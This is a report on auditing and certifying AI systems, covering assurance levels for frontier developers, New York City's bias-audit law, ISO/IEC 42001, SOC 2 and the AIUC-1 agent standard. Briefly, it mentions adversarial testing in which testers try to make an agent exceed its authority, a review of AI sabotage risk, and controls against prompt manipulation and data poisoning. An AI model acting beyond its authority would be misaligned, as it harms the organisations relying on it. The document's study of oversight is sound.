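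Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two sets and found them more truthful under the new rules. So the improvement came from giving firms better reasons to tell the truth, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues think each depended on the others. Higher pay would achieve little without checks, for example, because an auditor could keep the money and still take a bribe. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

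In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to plants across the state, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say in the match. J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed fee for the audit. Having a company pay for its own audit may therefore do little harm if it can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI. Gujarat's auditors had qualifications, term limits and the threat of losing their licences, but many still misreported. Proposals for AI auditing rely heavily on similar safeguards, such as accreditation, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. These safeguards may be necessary, but the Gujarat finding gives reason to doubt that they are enough.

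The size of the effect may not carry over to AI audits. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and the old system in Gujarat was so bad that almost any serious reform might have improved it. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI system, because a second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two competent AI auditors may choose different tests, and for many risks nobody has set a limit.

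Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but a random draw from a handful of AI specialists could assign experts on deception to assess biological risks. A regulator could instead draw from teams qualified for a particular audit, or choose a team itself.

Repeat checks look easier to adopt, but they would need adjusting. If a Gujarat auditor falsified ten readings, there was an 89% chance that a college would recheck at least one. But if an AI auditor completes two audits a year and a checker repeats one audit in five, there is a 64% chance that none of the auditor's work will be checked that year. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit, on a stored copy of the version the auditor examined, would be better.

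Brundage and colleagues cite the Gujarat evidence as a rare exception where little research exists, and they do not recommend a single payment model. The options they list include a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or by business customers in regulated industries. Insurers have a strong interest in accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they have less reason to care about harm for which nobody can claim.

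### Four levels of assurance

A developer can announce that it has passed an independent audit whether the auditor spent three weeks querying a model or a year reading internal files. To distinguish such audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The cost estimates come from Brundage and colleagues, who describe them as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Time and cost |
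|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, its written reasoning, the ability to switch some filters off, selected documents and a few interviews | The company's statements are largely true | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Partial view of the model's workings, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving her | Months; about $1 million or more |
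| 3, high | Everything inside all models, internal messages about safety, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one of several auditors is honest and competent | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all computers, inspection of hardware, surprise visits, several separate audit teams | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year |

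At each higher level, the main change is that the auditor has to assume less. At level 1, she can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the documents she receives. At level 2, she repeats some of the company's own tests and checks whether the model she examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppiness and selective reporting, but a determined company could still hide a system from her. A level 3 audit should catch most concealment. Level 4 is for situations where even a well-funded attempt to cheat must fail, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

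An audit's level describes how far readers can rely on its conclusion, not how favorable the conclusion is to the company, so a level 3 audit could find that a company is dangerous. The White House Accord does not set a level for its outside audits, so customers should ask which level an audit reached.

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares level 1 to the external evaluations that AI labs already use. Brundage and colleagues more precisely describe it as the peak of current practice, which most outside evaluators did not reach because they had only public access. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the first audits to reach level 1. METR examined the company's methods, test results and safeguards, some of which were not public. Even the best assessments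 focused on models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture.

They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

Levels 3 and 4 were judged not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. At level 3, an auditor must account for a company's computing power to rule out a secret training run, and nobody can yet do this reliably. The auditor also needs logs with a provable origin, tools that detect changes in a model automatically, and payment from someone other than the company. Level 4 also requires chips that can produce proof of what they have run, and auditors must destroy sample chips to check for tampering.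 The forecast was that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon, but both dates were marked as uncertain.

Brundage runs AVERI, the non-profit institute in Fortune's headline, which campaigns for such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that do assessments. They therefore stand to benefit from demand for audits, though they are frank about how little current audits can show. A more important limitation is that the levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how much more a level 2 audit finds than a level 1 audit. A developer could help measure this by hiding some known faults and having a different team audit it at each level.

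### A framework for more ordinary systems

Few banks or councils would spend $300,000 to audit one tool. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, designed their framework for a much wider range of organisations. An assessor works through it in four steps:

1. She identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users, and members of the communities that the system affects.
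2. She interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the original reason for building it to monitoring in use, and collects data, code, models and documents.
3. She grades the process and the outcome separately for each topic, on a scale of "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" and "industry-leading".
4. She gives the whole system one of four ratings and recommends improvements, based on what the next grade up requires.

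On whether a tool suits the organisation, for instance, a team gets the lowest grade for process if it never considered how staff do the job today, and the lowest grade for outcome if the old way of working was better. Separate grades make it harder to hide a bad result behind good paperwork. One of the four overall ratings is for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge, so a company cannot pass by refusing access.

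Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, and they interviewed four people who had worked on it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people, including three users. They also interviewed six experts: three from financial services, two lawyers from a car company and a director of a non-profit.

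They report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different settings and able to find problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need flexibility and that timing matters. The firm had already retired the tagging tool, so recommendations could not improve it, but the agency was still testing the housing tool.

The trials show that people can carry out the process on real systems and that it produces findings. They show much less about whether other assessors would succeed, because two members of the research team ran them. The team also revised the framework after using it on the tagging tool, so the housing tool is the only fresh test. If the framework worked in only half of all organisations, two trials would still both succeed a quarter of the time. Nobody from an affected community took part in either trial, although the framework includes them.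 This is a serious gap for a housing tool, because an applicant may know about an error that no official has noticed.

The experts' opinions are even weaker evidence. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, gave them a ten-minute presentation, and asked how usable and effective they expected the framework to be. None of this evidence measures whether the framework improves an AI system. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and describe a study that would settle the question by randomly assigning organisations to use the framework or not, then following their systems for several years. Having two assessors grade the same system independently would be a cheaper start and would at least show whether the grades depend on who awards them.

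### Britain's attempt to build a profession

A company that wants an audit also has to find a competent auditor, and there is no standard mark of quality to look for. The UK government addressed this in its roadmap of September 2025. It counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but independent assurance firms made up a relatively small part of it. The roadmap considered three ways to raise quality:

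| Option | What it would vouch for | What a client would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and conduct | Whether her firm gives her enough time and access |
| Process certification | A method of assurance | Whether the firm applies the method well on this job |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Whether this particular report is right |

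The government decided to start with individuals. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* describes the other two options as longer-term goals. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government thought the market was too young for general requirements that every assurance firm could meet. UKAS, the national accreditation body, would accredit firms based on global technical standards, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* describes as limited in number and scope. Starting with individuals seems sensible, because if UKAS accredited firms before anyone agreed what a good AI audit involves, accreditation would mean little and might protect the firms that got it first.

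Progress has been slow but visible. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop the AI auditing profession, led by BCS, the professional body for computing. The consortium's members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium will run for an initial term of one year and produce three main things: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from the companies they examine. techUK expects AI auditing to be the first specialism with its own professional certificate.

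All three products were still in progress in September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The field had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards. The form of the chosen option is also unsettled, because BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the choice between certification and registration as a question for the consortium to explore. The choice matters if registration lets a professional body strike off auditors who sign false reports, since a certificate of skill alone does not give it that power.

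The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance methods (OECD, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, 2026). A year later the fund had not opened for applications, although the National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to support the same aims. The government that wrote the roadmap left office in 2026, so the later stages depend on its successor.

The map of information needs may be the most useful product in the short term. An auditor who asks for incident records today has no published norm to cite, and having one would make a refusal harder to defend. But none of the consortium's three products changes who chooses or pays the auditor. A code of ethics could require auditors to disclose those facts, and until one does, a client can ask the auditor for them.

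## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary. In Britain, by contrast, companies can choose whether to have their AI audited. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York City's law was the first to make bias audits of commercial algorithms compulsory, so it is a useful test of what such a requirement achieves.

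Lawyers for employers expected the law to be a heavy burden. Freedberg, Ray and Paretti predicted in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools* that it would make a broad range of hiring software challenging, if not infeasible, to use. The more common complaint now is that hardly any employers visibly comply.

### Which tools the law covers and what employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer uses its score, ranking or other simplified output in one of three ways:

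- as the only basis for a decision;
- as one of several factors, with more weight than any other;
- to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The research institute Data & Society objected to the draft rule in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, partly because the draft defined the tools too narrowly.

If an employer interviews every applicant, then gives the CV tool's score 40% of the weight in its final decision and the interview and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If it changes the weights to a third each, the law no longer applies, although the tool is the same and may count against the same people. An employer can't avoid the law just by saying that its recruiters don't rely solely on the tool. But outsiders can't see how much weight the recruiters give it, and people often follow an AI's recommendations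 closely, as the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues showed.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. They don't have to register their tools or explain why they consider themselves exempt, and Wright and colleagues point out that nobody has a formal way to challenge their decisions.

An employer that uses a covered tool has three duties:

1. It must hire an independent auditor, who compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit must be less than a year old whenever the employer uses the tool.
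2. It must publish a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website.
3. It must notify applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process. The employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability.

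These duties fall on the employer, although the vendor usually controls the model and much of the data an auditor needs. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, job advertisement or applicant.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The table applies this calculation to two imaginary employers that use the same tool.

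| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 110 of 500 (22%) | 1.00 |
| Both, pooled | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 0.80 |

The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines on employment discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles such cases, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio above or below 0.8 does not determine whether an employer has broken the law.

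Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Employer A could publish its ratio of 0.50, keep using the tool and comply with the city's law, though it might lose a discrimination case under other laws. It could also avoid publishing that figure, because the city lets employers rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. A could instead publish the pooled ratio of 0.80, which just meets the benchmark, and its applicants could not tell that A selects women at half the rate of men.

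Pooling is useful because ratios from small samples are unreliable. If a tool gives every applicant the same 20% chance and an employer has 50 male and 50 female applicants, the lower of the two ratios will fall below 0.8 by luck more than half the time. But A has 500 applicants of each sex, and luck would produce a gap as large as A's only about once in 100,000 times. The city could require employers with enough applicants to publish their own figures beside the pooled ones.

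For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a large difference near the top, where employers usually choose. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers and 35 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.43.

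### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

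In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had earlier examined 13 different reports and found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. The first figure counts audits with any low ratio, while the second counts individual ratios, so the two results are closer than they look. If a report contains 30 ratios and each has a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of such reports will contain at least one low ratio.

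Neither result is strong evidence of how fair the tools are, because many of the audits rest on poor data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women, a ratio of 1.00, but another 250 applicants did not state their sex. If all 250 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 100 in 750 and their ratio 0.67.

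Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when the researchers assumed that they were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. The true figure could be even lower, but an employer that doesn't know which groups half its applicants belong to can't rule out a problem by publishing a ratio of 0.9.

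Auditors may also use "test data" when an employer has too little real data. About one report in six did so. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for imaginary applicants, so the resulting ratios don't measure how the tool treats real people.

Pooling data across employers also caused problems in practice. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all about tools from the vendor HireVue, seem to include results from the same analyses. The law allows this, but readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

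Employers and vendors still make broad claims based on these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

### How many employers publish

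To estimate how many employers comply, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not submit applications. The researchers then checked everything the students had found.

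| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit report and a notice that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

The sample combined employers found in a pilot search for audits, large internship providers, and companies that had hired Cornell graduates. It doesn't represent all employers in the city, and including the pilot group probably raised the number of audits found. The number of notices may be too low, because employers can send the notice to people after they apply. Students also missed some documents. When Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer organisation, emailed the employers, two supplied audits that the search hadn't found.

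A real job seeker would probably do worse than the students, who had received training. Students looking for an audit report clicked through 19 pages on average, and fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were. An applicant who finds an audit only after half an hour, if at all, is unlikely to use it to decide where to apply, though this was one of the main uses lawmakers hoped for.

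### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he judged the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, which may help explain the low number. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

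The main weakness of relying on complaints is that applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. An employer that publishes nothing and sends no notices is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that publishes a poor audit, and even a perfect helpline would not have fixed this.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and publication. These were not legal findings, and some companies may have had more than one possible violation. The difference is good evidence that DCWP's reviews were superficial. The results can't show how many employers comply, because the 32 companies came from lists of those that had already published audits.

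In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, defended the agency before the city council. She said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also described an "education-first approach" and said that DCWP had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

DCWP also told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had hardly looked for any. It agreed to adopt ten of his 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more use of the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations he had identified. Without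 these steps, the city lacks the evidence it would need to support its claim.

DCWP has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026. In May he told the council that DCWP had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

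Whether any of this has extended to Local Law 144 is less clear. Levine's testimony in May described cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but none under the bias audit law. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could still tighten if DCWP carried out the comptroller's recommendations. The council passed a related measure, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, but it only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and does not change private employers' duties.

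### Why so few audits are visible

An employer with no audit on its website may have broken the law or may have nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a situation in which an outsider can confirm compliance but not noncompliance.

The law certainly does not cover some employers. Many use no automated tool, or use one only to schedule interviews. One employer told the researchers that it used covered tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City in order to comply. That employer has obeyed the law, but nobody knows whether people treat its applicants more fairly than the software would have.

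Other employers use a tool but judge themselves exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The replies don't show how many of the 23 had no tool and how many had one they considered too minor to count. Even an employer can be unsure whether its tool is covered. One published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. This gap does not measure evasion, since such software may only store CVs.

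Legal advice may also discourage publication. An audit with low ratios could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC build a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's penalties. In interviews for a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. One employer also took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. The auditors' accounts are fairly strong evidence that some employers withhold results, because the auditors saw the audits themselves, but the accounts can't establish how common this is.

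The risk of publishing an audit may have changed since those interviews. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, doesn't require bias audits but allows courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, according to Cunningham and Witt. Unlike employers in New York City, who may have a reason to hide their tests, those in Connecticut may have a reason to show them to a court.

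When enforcement is weak, an employer risks little by interpreting the exemption too broadly or not publishing an audit. But weak enforcement alone doesn't prove that many employers do either.

The available data can't separate these explanations because nobody knows how many employers use covered tools. Among the 267 employers in the Cornell study with jobs in the city, 14 had published audits. That is 70% of the employers using covered tools if there were 20 of them, but only 7% if there were 200. A website without an audit doesn't show whether the employer has no covered tool, has misjudged the rule or is following its lawyer's advice. All of these probably happen, and given the comptroller's findings, DCWP is unlikely to have noticed the difference.

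Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep old versions. This would make audits easier to find and compare, but it wouldn't reveal employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. To identify them, the city could require every large employer to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses, how much weight it gives the results, and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply.

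DCWP could then inspect a random sample of the employers that claimed an exemption. If it examined 100 and found every claim correct, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such claims were wrong. That would be evidence for the city's belief that non-compliance is not widespread. If it found 30 mistaken claims, it would know that the law's definition, or employers' reading of it, was a large part of the problem.

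## Certification of AI management systems and AI agents

Companies that have their AI certified mostly do so by choice, often because a customer asks, whereas New York City requires employers to commission bias audits. Microsoft, for example, requires a certificate from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, according to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025). (Sigman works for Schellman, an American firm that sells such certificates.) A certificate can save customers from assessing the company themselves, but its value to them depends on who did the assessment and what they examined.

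### Who vouches for whom

Certification is a third party's formal statement that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. An attestation report is an accountant's signed opinion on whether a client describes its controls fairly and whether those controls are sound.

Suppose the bank wants to show its business partners that it manages its customer-service agent responsibly. It applies for certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The partners' trust then rests on a chain:

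1. The bank sets up its management system and hires a certification body to examine it.
2. The certification body, such as the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), audits the bank and issues the certificate.
3. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines the certification body. Sigman explains that it reviews the certifier's methods and the competence of its audit teams, watches an audit take place, and repeats the process every year.
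4. Accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate each other and agree to accept each other's work, so that a partner abroad can rely on the bank's certificate.

IAF used to run these international agreements for certifiers, and ILAC ran them for laboratories. The two associations merged on 1 January 2026, according to CertBetter, a blog by an ISO auditor. The agreements do not automatically cover every standard. IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) lists 12 standards, of which IAF's agreement covered seven. A foreign partner should therefore ask whether the current agreement covers ISO/IEC 42001.

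An accreditation body checks how the certifier works in general and might never look at this bank. Accreditation still matters because anyone can issue a certificate. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first certified against ISO/IEC 42001 before the standard's final draft was out. According to the audit firm Sensiba, ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, so a certificate issued before then cannot have come from a certifier that ANAB had accredited for this standard. A buyer can look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate and confirm the accreditation with that body.

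### From scope to renewal

The bank first chooses the certificate's scope, meaning the activities and AI systems it will cover. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four named services. A customer who uses a different AWS service can't assume the certificate applies to it.

In stage 1, the auditor reviews the bank's documents and checks whether it is ready for the full audit. She might find that the inventory omits the agent's power to draft repayment plans, or that the bank has not yet done an internal audit. Sigman says this stage typically takes one or two days.

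Sigman puts Stage 2 at one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditor examines practice by interviewing staff, watching them work and collecting evidence. She could ask a lending specialist to show her a rejected repayment plan, then trace it through the bank's records. She might also ask what happened the last time the supplier changed the model.

If the auditor finds that the bank has failed to meet a requirement, the bank must correct the failure and address its cause. For a serious failure, such as having no impact assessment for the agent, the certifier must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. For a minor one, such as a missing signature, it can accept a plan for the correction. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

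The certificate lasts three years. An auditor returns each year for a shorter surveillance audit, which covers the main processes and a sample of the controls in the standard's annex. To renew the certificate, the bank needs a full audit before it expires.

Prices are harder to estimate. The auditor behind CertBetter, who has 13 years' experience, says he has never seen a certification market this immature, and that consultants are still working out what to charge. As a rough estimate, the bank would pay £24,000 over three years if the first audit takes 12 days at £1,200 a day and each of two surveillance audits takes a third as long. Preparation may well cost more, since two employees who each earn £70,000 a year and spend half their time on it for six months would cost £35,000.

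The number of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is also unclear. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such figures, but Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives counts for 16 standards and omits this one. The survey counts only certificates from accredited certifiers, so it would miss unaccredited ones even if it covered ISO/IEC 42001.

### Rules for the certifiers

Auditors who have worked only in other fields, such as factory safety, may not know what to ask about a language model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that it sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to decide which certifiers to approve.

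ISO/IEC 42006 covers the generic and specialised technical knowledge of a certifier's staff and how they demonstrate it. It also covers conflicts of interest, outside experts, remote audits, access to the client's documents and the wording of certificates. Further clauses cover special audits between the scheduled ones, when to suspend a certificate or reduce its scope, and complaints, so a customer harmed by the agent can complain to the certifier as well as to the bank.

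The rules on audit time may matter most, because a certifier that competes on price has a reason to hurry. NSAI sets a base time from the number of employees involved in the AI system's life cycle, then adjusts it by percentages for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses, regulated sectors and reliance on other companies. Headcount is a better starting point for a bank than for a start-up where four people run an agent with a million users. If the start-up's base time were five days and the adjustments added 40%, the auditor would have seven days to assess a system that could do far more damage than the bank's.

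ISO/IEC 42006 makes certifiers that follow it more competent and consistent, but a management-system certificate still does not certify a product. ISO explains that a mark of conformity on an AI product requires a separate product scheme, which can reuse the management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests. The bank also still chooses and pays its certifier, which is a usual weakness of certification.

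### SOC 2 reports

American customers of software companies are more likely to ask for a SOC 2 report. For this attestation report, a licensed accountant examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the company chooses which of the other four to include.

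There are two types of report. Suppose the bank buys its agent software from a supplier that requires two engineers to approve every change. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether this control was suitably designed and in place as of a single date, say 30 June. For a Type 2 report, she also tests whether it worked throughout a period, often six or 12 months. A supplier could fix its procedures on 29 June and still get a clean Type 1 report, so a buyer should normally prefer Type 2.

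A Type 2 report is more informative than a certificate, because the accountant lists the tests she did and any failures she found. She can find several failures and still give a favourable overall opinion, so the failures need careful reading. Sample sizes matter too. If she checks 25 of 7,800 changes and finds no failures, she can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 11% of the changes, or almost 900, lacked approval.

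Two other parts of the report are easy to overlook. One lists the controls that the customer must run itself, such as removing former employees' access. The other lists outside companies whose controls the accountant did not examine, which may include the developer of the language model that an AI supplier uses.

SOC 2 has had no specific requirements on AI governance, as Sigman notes, although a company can add AI controls to the examination. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a draft, published in October, that would add "points of focus" on model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned data, training data and automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt it earlier. Accountants use points of focus as guidance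 in applying the criteria. A company can meet a criterion without satisfying every point, so a buyer who cares about prompt manipulation should check that the report includes a test of it.

Accountants quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, AICPA's magazine, warn that a push for high-volume SOC work, which some firms market as fast and easy, may reduce quality and objectivity.

### AIUC-1 and insurance for agents

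AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would require testers to attack the bank's agent to see what it will do. ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 audits do not require such tests. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, which cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An auditor examines the company's controls once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

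AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, shows how this would work for a refund. The auditor checks that the agent can use only approved payment tools, within set limits, and that the software records each use. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The resulting report gives the pass mark, the findings, any fixes and the retest result. The bank still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether an agent is under proper control, because the agent's instructions, permissions and connected software also affect what it does.

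In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the four largest accountancy firms to gain the certificate, for a platform of AI agents called aIQ Capture. The platform went through more than 900 tests, which revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to a KPMG representative quoted by CFO Dive. This is better evidence than a policy document, but if 900 tests were split evenly among ten kinds of failure, each kind would get 90. Even if the platform passed all 90, and the tests were independent, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 3.3%, with 95% confidence. The announcement also does not give the number of minor vulnerabilities.

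Quarterly tests are an improvement on annual ones. If a supplier's update introduces a fault at a random time, the next quarterly test is six or seven weeks away on average, while the next annual audit is six months away. But AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after any important change, so a company that changes its agent every week should not wait for the next quarterly test.

The three schemes divide the work differently:

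| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC, with a consortium of companies |
| Who approves the assessor | National accreditation body | US state licensing boards | AIUC |
| Who assesses | Certification body | Accountancy firm | AIUC runs the tests; an authorised auditor examines the controls |
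| Subject | Management of AI | Controls over an information system | An agent and the controls around it |
| Frequency | Yearly, with full renewal every three years | Usually yearly | Yearly audit, quarterly tests |
| What the buyer sees | A short certificate with its scope | A detailed report, usually in confidence | A certificate; test results if the company shares them |

AIUC has an unusual number of roles. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff first help a client fix its gaps, for example by updating policies and developing missing technical measures. AIUC then runs the tests, an outside firm such as Schellman gathers the audit evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. ISO's rules bar a certifier from advising a client on building the management system it will certify, because the certifier would be judging its own advice. AIUC's outside auditor provides a partial check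 but works under a scheme that AIUC controls.

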